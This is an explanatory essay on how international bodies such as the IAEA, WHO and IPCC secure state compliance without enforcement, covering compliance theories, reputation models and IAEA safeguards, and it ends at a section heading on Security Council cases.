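# International bodies that rely on moral authority: how the IAEA, WHO and IPCC influence states, why they struggle to bind them, and what an AI body with material leverage would change

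## What is moral authority, and how does it differ from enforcement?

An international organisation is a body that states create, usually by treaty, for ongoing work towards a common purpose. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes civilian nuclear technology and checks that states do not use it for military purposes. The World Health Organization (WHO) coordinates work on disease across borders, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate research for governments. None of them commands police or troops. When a government ignores such a body, the usual response is a report, a vote or a referral to another body.

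A rule can therefore bind a state in law even though nobody can make the state obey it. Inspectors, courts and bailiffs enforce a domestic tax law, but a state that breaks a treaty mostly risks its reputation. In *Introduction to international organizations*, Hurd describes this indirect threat to reputation as normal and direct punishment as the exception. States still obey much of the time. Most countries that lose a case at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, eventually change their policies as the court requires, although Hurd describes its enforcement powers as "essentially nil".

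*Moral authority* is the capacity to get others to defer without reward or penalty, because they see a body as principled, impartial or expert. *Enforcement* means imposing a cost on a state because it broke a rule. Most enforcement depends on *material leverage*, the capacity to give or withhold something a state needs, such as trade, finance, technology or supplies. A body can also use leverage without punishing anyone. Under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, a state struggling to phase out these chemicals can apply for technical and economic support. Röben, in *The Enforcement Authority of International Institutions*, calls that procedure a hugely influential model for later treaties.

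*Shaming*, which means publicly identifying and criticising a state for breaking a rule or norm, is harder to classify. Röben counts it as enforcement because a state loses prestige when an institution publishes its findings. Lost prestige is a cost, but the institution does not control it. Other governments, voters and investors decide whether to think less of the state. A lender, by contrast, can stop a loan without waiting for anyone's opinion. It is therefore clearer to treat shaming as a use of moral authority, and to keep the word enforcement for costs that a body can impose or order.

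### What a state has agreed to

States are sovereign, meaning that no higher legal authority stands over them, so international rules generally bind a state only because it consented to them. Even with consent, an institution created by treaty has authority only within that treaty's purposes and terms, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Authority* explains.

Hurd distinguishes a state's decision to join an organisation (Switzerland stayed out of the UN until 2002) from its later decisions about whether to comply each time a rule becomes inconvenient. *Exit*, a state's withdrawal from a treaty or organisation, is often legally easy. Under the IAEA's Statute, a member can now leave by giving written notice, and it still owes only that year's dues and whatever it promised under contracts for Agency projects.

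How much a state has agreed to depends on the kind of text in front of it.

A treaty binds the states that ratify it. The World Health Assembly, where all WHO members sit, adopts WHO regulations by vote, and these then bind every member that does not reject them within a set period. States have no duty to follow a recommendation. The UN General Assembly, where every member state has a vote, can only "make recommendations" to states under Article 10 of the UN Charter, and Hurd thinks it makes little sense to mock its resolutions for being ignored. Many states would probably never have joined the UN if the General Assembly had been able to compel them. In Hurd's view, the General Assembly's influence lies in defining what counts as legitimate behaviour, and counting obeyed resolutions would not measure that.

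A scientific finding is even weaker as law, because it contains no request or instruction. When the IPCC reports how much the planet has warmed, a government can dispute or disregard the figure but cannot violate it.

Some duties fall between these types. Members of the International Labour Organization must bring each new labour convention before their national legislature, but the legislature may vote it down. So a *binding rule* is one that a state is legally obliged to follow, even if the obligation is small or no one can enforce it.

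### Where the authority comes from

*Rules for the World* (2004), by the political scientists Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore, gives the best-known explanation of why governments listen to international bodies that can neither compel nor pay them. It treats these organisations as bureaucracies and defines authority as the ability to use institutional position and argument to get others to defer. The book identifies four sources of authority, which Zomerhuis (2015) sets out in *Inside Bureaucracy Authority & Autonomy*, a master's thesis that tests the framework against the daily life of one UN agency.

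- **Rational-legal authority** rests on impersonal rules and procedures. When IAEA inspectors find a breach, they report it to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board of Governors, which must call on the state to put things right. Each step follows from a written rule and not from anyone's personal wishes.
- **Delegated authority** comes from a task that states have handed over. The General Assembly gave UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestine refugees, its mandate to assist them. Mandates stretch, though. Zomerhuis, who spent five months as an intern in the agency's Brussels office, points out that the office's main work, advocacy and fundraising, was no part of that mandate. The agency had added it on its own initiative.
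- **Moral authority**, in Barnett and Finnemore's narrow sense, belongs to an organisation that stands for widely shared principles. The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, can claim to act for refugees anywhere, while a government answers to its own citizens.
- **Expert authority** comes from specialised knowledge, and the IPCC has little else to rely on.

Moral authority, in the broad sense defined earlier, includes the third and fourth of these, along with the reputation for impartiality that rule-bound officials can earn. Delegated authority is different because states lend it and can take it back.

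A person can be *in* authority, like a judge, whose rulings count because of the office, or *an* authority, like a doctor, whose advice counts because of what the doctor knows. Much scholarship recognises only the judge's kind. Hooghe and colleagues (2017), in *International Authority*, define political authority as the power to make collective decisions based on "a recognized obligation to obey". Peterson (2022), in *Understanding Intergovernmental Organizations and their Member States*, goes further and writes that those subject to authority must do as they are told or accept punishment. On either definition the IPCC has no authority, which seems wrong, because governments defer to its reports without being obliged to.

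Peterson's account is more helpful on how an organisation gradually loses authority. Governments judge its instructions first by whether they look relevant to the goal, and later by whether following them worked. If the instructions fail often enough, governments will become less willing to listen, whatever the organisation's charter says.

Sending (2017) makes a good objection to the four-part scheme in *Recognition and liquid authority*: "A classification is no theory". The UN's peacekeeping department and its department for economic and social affairs share the same rules, staff system and principles, but the first acquired the authority to manage UN peacekeeping, while the second is almost invisible in the governance of the world economy. A list of sources of authority cannot explain this difference, because it treats authority as something an organisation owns. Sending argues that authority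 exists between actors and depends on whether others recognise it. Sending also draws on work showing that principled authority reaches only those who already share the principle. This is a serious limit, because the states an organisation most needs to influence often do not share its principles.

### Speaking, inspecting and withholding

International bodies differ in what they can do to a state that is not cooperating. All of them can publish findings, issue advice and criticise. Fewer can inspect, which is one form of *verification*. Verification means checking by inspection, measurement or records whether a state does what it has promised. Fewer still can give or withhold something that matters to the state.

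The last power often belongs to the members more than to the organisation. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) holds money and can itself refuse a further loan. The World Trade Organization has no goods to withhold, so it authorises the injured member to impose trade sanctions. Some proposals for an international AI body rely on this kind of power. The body would control access to *compute* (the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI models) to govern *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

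The IAEA, the WHO and the IPCC have different legal ties to the UN, though all three are commonly known as UN bodies. Only the WHO is a *specialised agency*, an autonomous organisation linked to the UN by agreement under Articles 57 and 63 of the UN Charter. The IAEA is also autonomous, with its own statute, and reports to the UN under a separate relationship agreement. The IPCC is an intergovernmental panel created by the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP).

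| Body | Legal status | Power to make binding rules | Power to inspect | Penalties available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Autonomous organisation that reports to the UN | Narrow: its safety rules bind projects it assists; inspection agreements bind the states that sign them | Yes, where a state has accepted inspection | Cutting assistance, recalling materials, suspending membership rights |
| WHO | UN specialised agency | Yes: health regulations bind members that do not opt out | None without the state's consent | Suspending votes and services, mainly over unpaid dues |
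| IPCC | Intergovernmental panel created by the WMO and UNEP | None | None | None |

Of the three bodies, the IAEA appears to have the strongest formal powers, but they are limited. Its inspectors have a right of access "at all times to all places and data", and to any person whose job involves the nuclear material in question, but only in the Agency's own projects and in arrangements where the parties have asked it to apply safeguards, its term for these checks. Its penalties are limited too. Curtailing assistance hurts only a state that receives assistance, and suspending membership takes a two-thirds vote of the members present and voting. Beyond these penalties, the Agency can only report the breach to its members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council.

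### The Security Council and the veto

The fifteen-member Security Council is the only UN organ that can order sanctions on any state. This power comes from three articles of the UN Charter. Article 39 lets the Council determine that a threat to peace exists. Article 41 lets it decide on measures short of force, such as cutting trade, finance or transport links. In Article 25, all UN members agree to "accept and carry out" its decisions. The General Assembly can recommend sanctions, but no state has promised to act on its recommendations. The ICJ's judgments bind only the states in the case, and if one refuses to comply, the winner has to take the matter to the Council. Governments also impose their own sanctions, but they cannot oblige other states to join in.

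A Council resolution on such matters needs nine votes, and it "automatically fails" if any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) votes against it (Global Issues, *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran*, 2026). An abstention does not count as a veto. Because a permanent member may veto measures against itself or any state it chooses to protect, the Council's power over "any state" does not extend to those states in practice.

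In September 2026, for example, the IAEA's Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for breaching its nuclear obligations. It was the first such referral in 20 years, according to The Express Tribune's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Eight days later, Russia and China vetoed a related United States draft resolution to extend the panel of experts that monitored sanctions on Iran. Eleven members voted for it and two abstained, as Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reported. Russia argued that the meeting had no legal basis because the underlying resolution had expired in October 2025. Western envoys accused the two countries of shielding Iran. On 1 October the General Assembly met to examine the veto, which it has no power to overturn.

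### Compliance and effectiveness

A state may do what a rule requires for reasons unrelated to the rule. *Compliance* is conduct that matches a rule, whatever the reason for it. *Effectiveness* is how far a rule changes conduct from what it would otherwise have been. Suppose a treaty requires each member to cut a pollutant by 20 per cent. One country complies with a cut of 30 per cent, but only because its old factories were closing anyway, so the treaty had no effect on it. Its neighbour had planned no cut, tries to meet the target because of the treaty, and manages 15 per cent. The neighbour is in breach, although it is the only one of the two whose conduct the treaty changed.

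What matters is what Röben calls "contra-factual compliance", meaning compliance that would not otherwise occur. It is hard to observe because nobody sees what the state would have done without the rule. This makes the ICJ's good compliance record hard to interpret. Losing states may obey because they value the rule of law, or because they fear that other countries will stop making agreements with them. But Hurd notes that the only cases to get all the way through the court may be ones that both sides are comfortable letting it settle. The compliance rate would then be high mainly because of which cases get that far, and would be little evidence of the court's power over a government determined to resist.

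## Why would a state obey a body that cannot punish it?

Nobody knows how often states keep their promises, which makes it hard to explain why they do. The American lawyer Louis Henkin wrote that nations observe "almost all of their obligations almost all of the time", and other scholars often repeat the line. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, knew of no one who had offered evidence for it and doubted that anyone could do the counting. For example, Iraq respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia but invaded Iran and Kuwait, and it is unclear how to weigh its compliance against its violations. Simmons (1998), in *Compliance with International Agreements*, finds it far from clear what total a compliance rate would be calculated from.

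Realists, who explain world politics by power and interest, think that states keep agreements only while it suits them. Chayes and Chayes consider this claim equally untestable, because any calculation meant to establish it would be circular. Claims about what usually causes a breach and what ends it are narrower and easier to check.

### Breaches as problems to manage

Chayes and Chayes assume that states generally tend to comply with treaties, and they give three reasons why this is plausible. First, governments have little time to reconsider the advantages and drawbacks of every treaty, so officials follow the rules by default, and anyone who proposes breaking one has to work hard to persuade the others. Second, states negotiate treaties to suit their interests. Third, states accept that they ought to keep agreements, or they would not spend years arguing over the wording.

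If this is right, most breaches are not decisions to cheat. Chayes and Chayes blame three other things.

- **Ambiguity.** The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main trade treaty before the World Trade Organization, prohibited import quotas. The Nixon administration's lawyers therefore arranged for Japanese steelmakers to limit their own sales to the United States "voluntarily". Whether this broke the rule is open to argument.
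- **Incapacity.** A government can stop testing nuclear weapons by deciding to stop. To cut sulphur dioxide it has to regulate power stations and drivers, which takes money and skilled officials. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half of its members had fully reported their use of the main ozone-damaging chemicals. Most of the others were developing countries that could not do so without technical help.
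- **Delay.** Large economic changes take years, so a snapshot can make a slow reformer look like a cheat.

Three remedies follow from these causes: better ways to settle disputes over meaning, financial and technical help, and enough openness for others to see what each state is doing. Downs and his co-authors, who criticize this approach, call it the *managerial school*. Its main tool against a stubborn government is what Chayes and Chayes call "jawboning". Other states and officials ask the government to explain itself and answer each excuse until the government must either comply or openly defy the rule.

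Their best example is a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. A 1972 treaty with the United States required early-warning radars to stand on the edge of the country and face outward. This one stood about 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across Siberia. The Soviet government claimed for years that it was for tracking objects in space, then admitted the breach and agreed to dismantle it. But the United States had combined persuasion with another pressure, by tying progress on future arms agreements to the outcome.

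The managerial school predicts that clearer rules and practical help will reduce breaches even where nobody threatens a penalty. This view would be hard to defend if capable governments often broke clear rules and stopped only when someone penalized them.

### High compliance and easy treaties

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states mostly comply and that enforcement is rare, but deny that this makes enforcement unimportant. In their analogy, a school board member checks whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the district's orchestras by counting the wrong notes at fifteen concerts. She finds very few and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, but the orchestras may have switched to easier music.

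States choose their treaties, and they rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect to break. This creates a *selection problem* in compliance rates. A high rate may mean that states will keep any promise without enforcement, or that they only make promises that need little of it. Distinguishing between these explanations requires knowing a treaty's *depth of cooperation*, which is how far states must depart from what they would have done without it.

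Many of the treaties that states obey require little change from them. SALT II, a 1979 nuclear arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, allowed the total number of weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Most of the cuts in ozone-damaging emissions came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol, and Downs and colleagues cite economists who think the treaty mainly formalized reductions that polluters were already prepared to make.

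They also use a simple model to show why deeper treaties should need more punishment. Two states each charge a 100 per cent tariff on the other's goods, and both would gain from cutting tariffs together. Each would gain even more in the short run if only the other cut, and as the agreed cut gets larger, this temptation grows faster than the treaty's benefits. With the model's invented payoffs, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than 37.19 per cent. The exact figures depend on those payoffs, but the pattern is more general.

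The *enforcement school* therefore predicts that penalties will grow as rules get stricter, and that deep agreements without penalties will be rare or widely broken. International fisheries commissions fit this prediction well. Eleven of them issued weakly enforced rules, and compliance was poor until recently. Rich countries could have monitored their own fleets but saw little point in restraining them while others ignored the limits.

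A deep agreement that states kept without the threat of punishment would count against the theory. Downs and colleagues acknowledge some possible examples from the end of the Cold War, including a treaty that cut American and Soviet nuclear warheads by 40 per cent. They reply that the Soviet political system was collapsing, so earlier Soviet behaviour is a poor guide to what would have happened without the treaty. This is reasonable, but it reveals a weakness in the theory. Judging how deep an agreement is requires a guess about what states would have done without it, and a defender of the theory can revise that guess whenever a case doesn't fit.

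Both schools cite the rules on oil pollution from tankers as a success. Tankers used to pump out ballast water mixed with oil, and from 1954 a treaty limited how much oil they could discharge. Captains exceeded the limit many times over, and nobody could easily check what they did in mid-ocean. In 1978 governments required new tankers to have separate ballast tanks, which any port inspector could see. Compliance became almost perfect. Chayes and Chayes credit the better-designed rule. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could also turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate, and that a single day's detention cost its operator about $20,000, far more than the usual fine.

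The two accounts are compatible. The power to detain ships is little use if nobody can see a breach, and shipowners have no reason to pay for extra tanks if a visible breach has no consequences. The International Maritime Organization, which oversees these rules, could leave detention to its members because they controlled the ports.

### Reputation as a calculation

A state might also keep its word so that other states will trust it later. Thompson, reviewing a 2008 book by the legal scholar Andrew Guzman, lists three incentives that could make even a selfish state comply: *reciprocity* (others stop cooperating in return), *retaliation* (others punish the breach) and *reputation* (others become less willing to make agreements with it). Reputation is the most relevant to a body without penalties, because other governments can avoid agreements with an offender simply to protect themselves,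 without setting out to punish it.

The argument fits in one line. A state complies if

**g ≤ p × L × d/(1 − d)**

Here *g* is the one-off gain from cheating, *p* is the chance of detection, and *L* is the loss in each later period once others know. The weight that the government puts on the next period compared with this one is *d*, which lies between 0 and 1. A loss of *L* next period counts as *d* × *L* today, the same loss one period later counts as *d*² × *L*, and so on. Continued indefinitely, these losses add up to *L* × *d*/(1 − *d*). Multiplying by *p* accounts for the chance that the cheating goes undetected.

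Suppose cheating brings a gain of 5. The right-hand side of the formula is the largest gain a government would forgo, and the table shows how this threshold changes.

| Situation | p | L | d | Threshold | Result when g = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient government | 0.5 | 2 | 0.9 | 9 | Complies |
| Impatient government | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | Cheats |
| Impatient government, certain detection | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | Cheats |
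| Impatient government, added material penalty | 0.5 | 12 | 0.5 | 6 | Complies |

Reputation alone is enough to make a patient government comply, but not an impatient one, such as a government whose leader expects to lose office next year. Perfect inspection would not change the impatient government's decision, because it only doubles a small expected loss, but a material penalty that adds 10 to the loss in each later period would. The formula also fits the enforcement school's argument, since a deeper treaty means a larger *g*.

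The formula predicts that states will comply more when violations are likely to be detected and when governments expect to need many future agreements. Evidence that neither factor affects compliance would count against it.

### Where the calculation goes wrong

The formula treats a damaged reputation as permanent. If other governments forget, or a new leader gets a fresh start, the loss ends and the sum has fewer terms. For the patient government in the table, the loss has to last at least eight periods to outweigh a gain of 5. Penalties may not last either. *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* (Downs and Jones, 2002) describes oil producers who agree to end their pact forever if one of them pumps too much. Ending the pact eventually hurts them all, so the offender can propose that they return to limiting production. If the producers can foresee this, the original threat isn't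 credible.

The formula also treats *g* and *L* as separate, but they are connected. Guzman (2006), in *Reputation and International Law*, argues that a state's reputation changes only when its conduct surprises people. Iceland would earn no credit for keeping a promise not to invade Lesotho. A government in the middle of a civil war loses little by neglecting an environmental treaty, because nobody expected its officials to go into the war zone. Other states expect a country with a good reputation to resist more temptation before it breaks a commitment than a country with a bad one. Reputation therefore restrains a state least when the temptation is obviously so large that any state would give in, because others then expect a breach and think no worse of the state that commits it.

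Guzman accepts that this happens more often in national security than in trade. *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion*, an article on security law, argues that scholars have defined the loss too narrowly by counting only exclusion from future treaties, because breaking a security rule can also mark a state as a threat. Chayes and Chayes similarly argued that a Soviet missile defence system would have led to a limited American response if no treaty had existed, but would have provoked hostility "across the board" if it breached one. These are arguments about what governments would do, not measurements of what they did, but they are a good reason not to assume that *L* is always small in security matters.

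#### One reputation or many

Downs and Jones doubt that a state has a single reputation to lose. If a teenager you have known for years makes a mess of your website, you will not hire him to teach programming, but you may still trust him to look after your house. They think governments reason the same way, so a breach lowers trust only in agreements that become harder to keep in similar circumstances and that the state values no more than the one it broke. A state that drops a minor fishing agreement therefore gives its military allies almost no reason to doubt its commitment to them.

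This tends to favour powerful states. Where members can exclude one another from the benefits, as in trade, most governments value their relationship with a large economy more than one with a small economy. They will accept greater losses before breaking a promise to the large economy, and breaking other promises does less to make the large economy doubt them.

Guzman replies that separate reputations make the effect uneven but do not remove it. If the United States cares more about future trade deals than about environmental ones, and only its trade record affects its trade reputation, then a trade breach hurts it more and an environmental breach hurts it less. The influence of a body such as the IPCC or the WHO therefore depends heavily on whether governments expect to need further agreements on climate or health.

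Downs and Jones explain sanctions in an unrelated area as a way to apply pressure, rather than as evidence that a state has a single reputation. The United States used trade as material leverage when it periodically threatened to oppose China's entry into the World Trade Organization because of China's human rights record. It did not also threaten to keep China out of environmental or arms agreements, as it would have done if it had concluded that China could not keep a promise.

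#### Disagreement about what counts as a breach

A breach harms a state's reputation only if observers recognise it as one. They disagree, for example, about whether the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN human rights treaty, can apply to what a state does outside its own territory. *Self-Presentation in International Law* reports that a growing number of interpreters, including the UN Human Rights Committee and the International Court of Justice, accept that it can. The United States has long rejected that reading. The Committee may therefore see a violation in US conduct abroad that US officials consider lawful.

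Governments can make disputes over treaty compliance harder to settle by keeping their reasoning secret. When the Reagan administration wanted to test space-based missile defences, a legal unit in the Defense Department checked each test against detailed internal rules and concluded that the programme complied with the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The rules were classified, so Soviet lawyers could not examine them.

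Disagreement over whether conduct is a breach has the same effect in the formula as poor detection. Suppose the chance of discovery remains 0.5 but only half of the governments whose opinion matters regard the conduct as a breach. The patient government's threshold falls from 9 to 4.5, and it now cheats. An international body can help without punishing anyone. If enough governments trust its judgement, its finding settles whether a breach occurred, and the threshold rises again. This works only if they consider the body impartial.

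#### Leaders who gain from defiance

Governments make a state's decisions, and a leader's interests can differ from the country's. Guzman notes that ignoring a human rights treaty may benefit a state, or at least its political leaders. A leader who jails opponents to stay in power benefits personally, while the damage to the state's reputation affects the whole country.

Criticism may even help such a leader. If being seen to defy foreigners wins more support at home than it loses abroad, *L* is negative, and a higher chance of exposure makes cheating more attractive. A later section covers the evidence on whether public criticism backfires.

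Domestic politics can also give governments a reason to want weak enforcement, which helps to explain why so many bodies lack penalties. Downs and colleagues describe leaders who support free trade in general but know that a recession will bring demands for protection from industries they dare not offend. They prefer penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough to let them cheat when they need to.

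Simmons also describes research on legal disputes suggesting that governments find it politically easier to make a concession when an authoritative outsider requires it. For example, a minister who already wants to cut a subsidy can blame the ruling. The body has real influence here because it helps one side of a domestic argument, but that influence depends on someone inside the government wanting the same result.

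### Legitimacy

So far these explanations have mostly taken a government's aims as fixed. The legal scholar Thomas Franck asked instead why powerful states obey rules that have no power behind them. The answer in Franck's *Legitimacy in the International System* (1988) is that some rules exert a "pull" towards compliance because states believe that they came about through a proper process. Franck names four properties that strengthen the pull:

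- *determinacy*, meaning that the rule is clear;
- *symbolic validation*, the ceremony and tradition that mark a rule or institution as authoritative;
- *coherence*, meaning that the rule treats like cases alike;
- *adherence*, meaning that the rule fits the wider system of rules about how to make and apply rules.

If two rules are equally burdensome to obey and carry the same penalty, Franck's theory predicts that states will more often obey the one with more of these properties. The theory would be wrong if states obeyed both equally, or dropped the more legitimate rule just as quickly when it became more burdensome. It is easy to make the test circular by inferring a rule's legitimacy from the fact that states obey it.

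Clarity is not a good test either, because the rival theories agree that clearer rules improve compliance. The managerial school would expect a clear rule to leave less room for honest mistakes. A clear rule also makes observers more likely to agree that a state has breached it, which strengthens the pressure of reputation. More detail does not always help, though. Chayes and Chayes observe that the North Atlantic Treaty has lasted well with very general language, while highly detailed treaties create loopholes.

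Coherence and fair process are better tests of whether legitimacy affects compliance. Suppose a body applies a rule to its sponsors' rivals but excuses its sponsors' allies. The rule is as clear as before, and the penalties for a rival are unchanged. If the rivals then comply less, legitimacy is a plausible explanation. Guzman's model excludes this possibility because he assumes, rather than finds, that legitimacy does not affect states. The assumption makes the model easier to use.

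### How norms take hold

In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), Martha Finnemore (co-author of *Rules for the World*) and the political scientist Kathryn Sikkink examined where such beliefs come from. They describe a three-stage life cycle for *norms*, which are shared standards of proper behaviour for a particular kind of actor.

1. **Emergence.** Campaigners, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, try to persuade governments that a familiar practice is wrong. They often work through an international organisation, which gives them a platform and access to officials.
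2. **Cascade.** Once enough states have accepted the norm, others follow quickly. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that this tipping point rarely comes before about a third of states have joined, and that some states matter more than others. Late adopters may face little demand at home and join because they want other states to accept them as respectable.
3. **Internalisation.** Officials learn the norm in their training and apply it as routine, until hardly anyone debates it. Women's right to vote went through all three stages. It was once a radical demand, and few governments would now argue against it.

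Persuasion can reduce *g* in the formula, because a government that has come to see a practice as wrong gains less from it. *L* rises during a cascade, because a state that stays out is increasingly alone. After internalisation, a state may make no calculation at all.

The theory predicts that states will adopt a norm slowly at first and then in a rush, and will keep complying even when they could gain by cheating. It would count against the theory if many states abandoned a norm they had taken for granted as soon as it hurt their interests, or if a rush of signatures left conduct unchanged. Chayes and Chayes concede that some governments joined human rights treaties without seriously intending to keep them, but still think these treaties gave legitimacy to the movements that overthrew authoritarian governments in Latin America and Eastern Europe in the 1980s. The selection problem also applies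 here, because norms that demand little will spread more easily, so a long list of successful norms may contain few that required real sacrifice.

The ban on ivory shows how difficult it is to separate these explanations. In 1989 the members of the main treaty on trade in endangered species voted to prohibit all commercial trade in elephant ivory. Any member could legally opt out. Japan, a major buyer, chose not to, and the head of its Environment Agency said that it wanted "to avoid isolation in the international community", which seems to fit a norm cascade. The United States had also hinted at trade sanctions, and Japan's offer to host the next meeting would probably have failed if it had opted out. Concern for its standing, a small diplomatic prize and a material threat all gave Japan reason to accept the ban, and we cannot tell from its decision alone which mattered most.

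Downs and colleagues emphasize punishment, but they believe that changes in ideas, technology, prices and domestic politics have together produced more cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined. They object that policymakers know relatively little about how to bring about such changes, and rather more about what happens when they raise a penalty.

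## How does the IAEA secure compliance, and where does its power end?

The IAEA is the only one of the three bodies that regularly sends inspectors to check whether a state has kept its word. Most of its access comes from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, the same five that hold vetoes in the Security Council. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons. Article III, quoted in Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS*, obliges them to accept IAEA safeguards so that the Agency can verify that promise.

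### From declaration to inspection

Each state signs its own safeguards agreement, but the Agency has a standard text, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972). The text covers all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, starting at the point where uranium is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched. *Enrichment* raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need less than 5 per cent, and weapons-grade uranium has about 90 per cent.

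The state does the first count of its nuclear material. Its operators divide each plant into *material balance areas*, zones in which they can measure everything that enters and leaves, and send the Agency an itemised list for each one. The list gives the material's type, quantity, form and location, and any change since the last report (Krawec, 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*).

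Accountants then compare what should be there with what is there:

**material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock**

Suppose a plant opens the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 500 kg and ships out 450 kg. It should have 350 kg left, so if the closing measurement is 346 kg, 4 kg is unaccounted for. This does not prove that anyone took it, because scales have errors and material sticks to pipes. The Agency therefore reports the missing amount together with its margin of error, which grows with the size of the plant. At this plant, a 1 per cent error on the 800 kg handled would be 8 kg, the amount the Agency treats as enough for a bomb.

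Inspectors check the state's figures against their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to detect movement of nuclear material between visits. The state keeps some control over this process. It can object to an individual inspector, and the Agency must then propose another, though repeated refusals go to the Board of Governors. The Agency may request only the minimum information it needs and must keep most of what it learns confidential, which limits its ability to shame a state. Specific findings go to the Board, and the public sees them if the Board votes to release them, as it did with the Director General's reports on Iran in June 2025.

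#### How much material counts

Inspectors cannot pursue every missing gram, so they work with a threshold called a *significant quantity*. This is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive, after allowing for losses in processing (Moore 2025, *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*). The Agency sets it at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (20 per cent or more). For less enriched uranium, the threshold is 75 kg of uranium-235, because the material needs further enrichment.

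The threshold determines how often inspectors visit, since they aim to visit often enough that a state can't divert a significant quantity unnoticed between inspections. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. If the IAEA did the same, Moore estimates that it would have to inspect about twice as often, and its members would have to pay for that. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats a proposal for a much larger change, which would cut the plutonium and highly enriched uranium thresholds by a factor of about eight. If those lower thresholds are right, the Agency could meet its own inspection goals and still miss enough material for a weapon.

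News reports about Iran often cite a figure based on the same yardstick. Before the strikes of June 2025, the Agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. That uranium contains at most about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC* reports that it would be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further.

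#### The Additional Protocol

Checking a state's declaration works badly if the state has left whole buildings out of it. Iraq secretly tried to enrich uranium in the 1980s while it had a safeguards agreement, and inspectors established this only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War.

In 1997 the Board approved the Additional Protocol, a model for a second agreement that also covers undeclared activities. The state has to describe its whole nuclear industry, including research and the manufacture of sensitive equipment. Inspectors can ask to visit places the state never declared, usually with 24 hours' notice. According to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*, two hours' notice is enough for certain inspections at declared facilities. Inspectors can also take swabs and soil samples, which can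 reveal work that ended years earlier because uranium particles are hard to remove completely.

A state can refuse to join the protocol, but once the protocol is in force there, the state is bound by it. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that 137 of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements also had the protocol that year. The Agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of those 137. For another 61, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared. The other 45 states had no protocol, so inspectors had much less chance of finding anything hidden there.

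### What happens after a breach

Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, when inspectors find a breach, the case goes from the Director General to the Board and then to the Security Council. The Board's 35 member governments decide by a simple majority of those voting whether non-compliance has occurred, and no member has a veto. The Agency's own penalties come last, and only if the state fails to correct the breach within "a reasonable time".

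The wording requires the Board to report non-compliance to the Security Council, but it sets no deadline and leaves penalties optional. The Board has used the lack of a deadline to bargain. It found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025 and did not report it to the Council until September 2026. In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the Western sponsors of the September resolution called reporting a "mandatory obligation" and listed the meetings at which the Board had postponed it.

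The Board can also report a state to the Security Council without proving a breach. Under the standard safeguards agreement, it is enough that the IAEA cannot verify that no nuclear material has gone to weapons. Without this rule, a government could protect itself by keeping inspectors out and pointing to the lack of evidence. The state can take most other disputes under the agreement to arbitration, but not this finding.

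### Technology in exchange for inspection

The Agency's founders expected it to have more to withhold from states. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed an international stock of nuclear material for peaceful use, a more modest idea than the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under international ownership. Under the IAEA Statute, which follows Eisenhower's design, members could give the Agency uranium and plutonium to store, and states with approved projects could apply for a share. A recipient had to promise not to use the help for military purposes and to accept inspection. If the recipient broke the promise, the Agency could stop the supply and take back what it had provided.

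This would have given the Agency material leverage of its own, but exporting governments preferred to sell reactors and fuel directly, and the Agency never became an important supplier. The exchange survived in the NPT, which recognises every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy. Since 1992 the main exporters have generally refused to sell reactors and fuel to non-nuclear-weapon states that do not accept inspection of all their nuclear material. The exporters, rather than the Agency, can therefore still threaten to withhold technology.

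The threat of losing foreign nuclear supplies matters less to a state that can make its own. Iran's power reactor at Bushehr runs on uranium from Russia, and inspectors still visit it. Iran built its own enrichment plants, so no supplier can shut them down by withholding fuel, and inspectors cannot enter the ones that the United States and Israel bombed. This fits the idea that states that depend on foreign suppliers are more likely to let inspectors in, but Bushehr was also undamaged, so Iran had less reason to keep inspectors out.

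### Five countries before the Security Council

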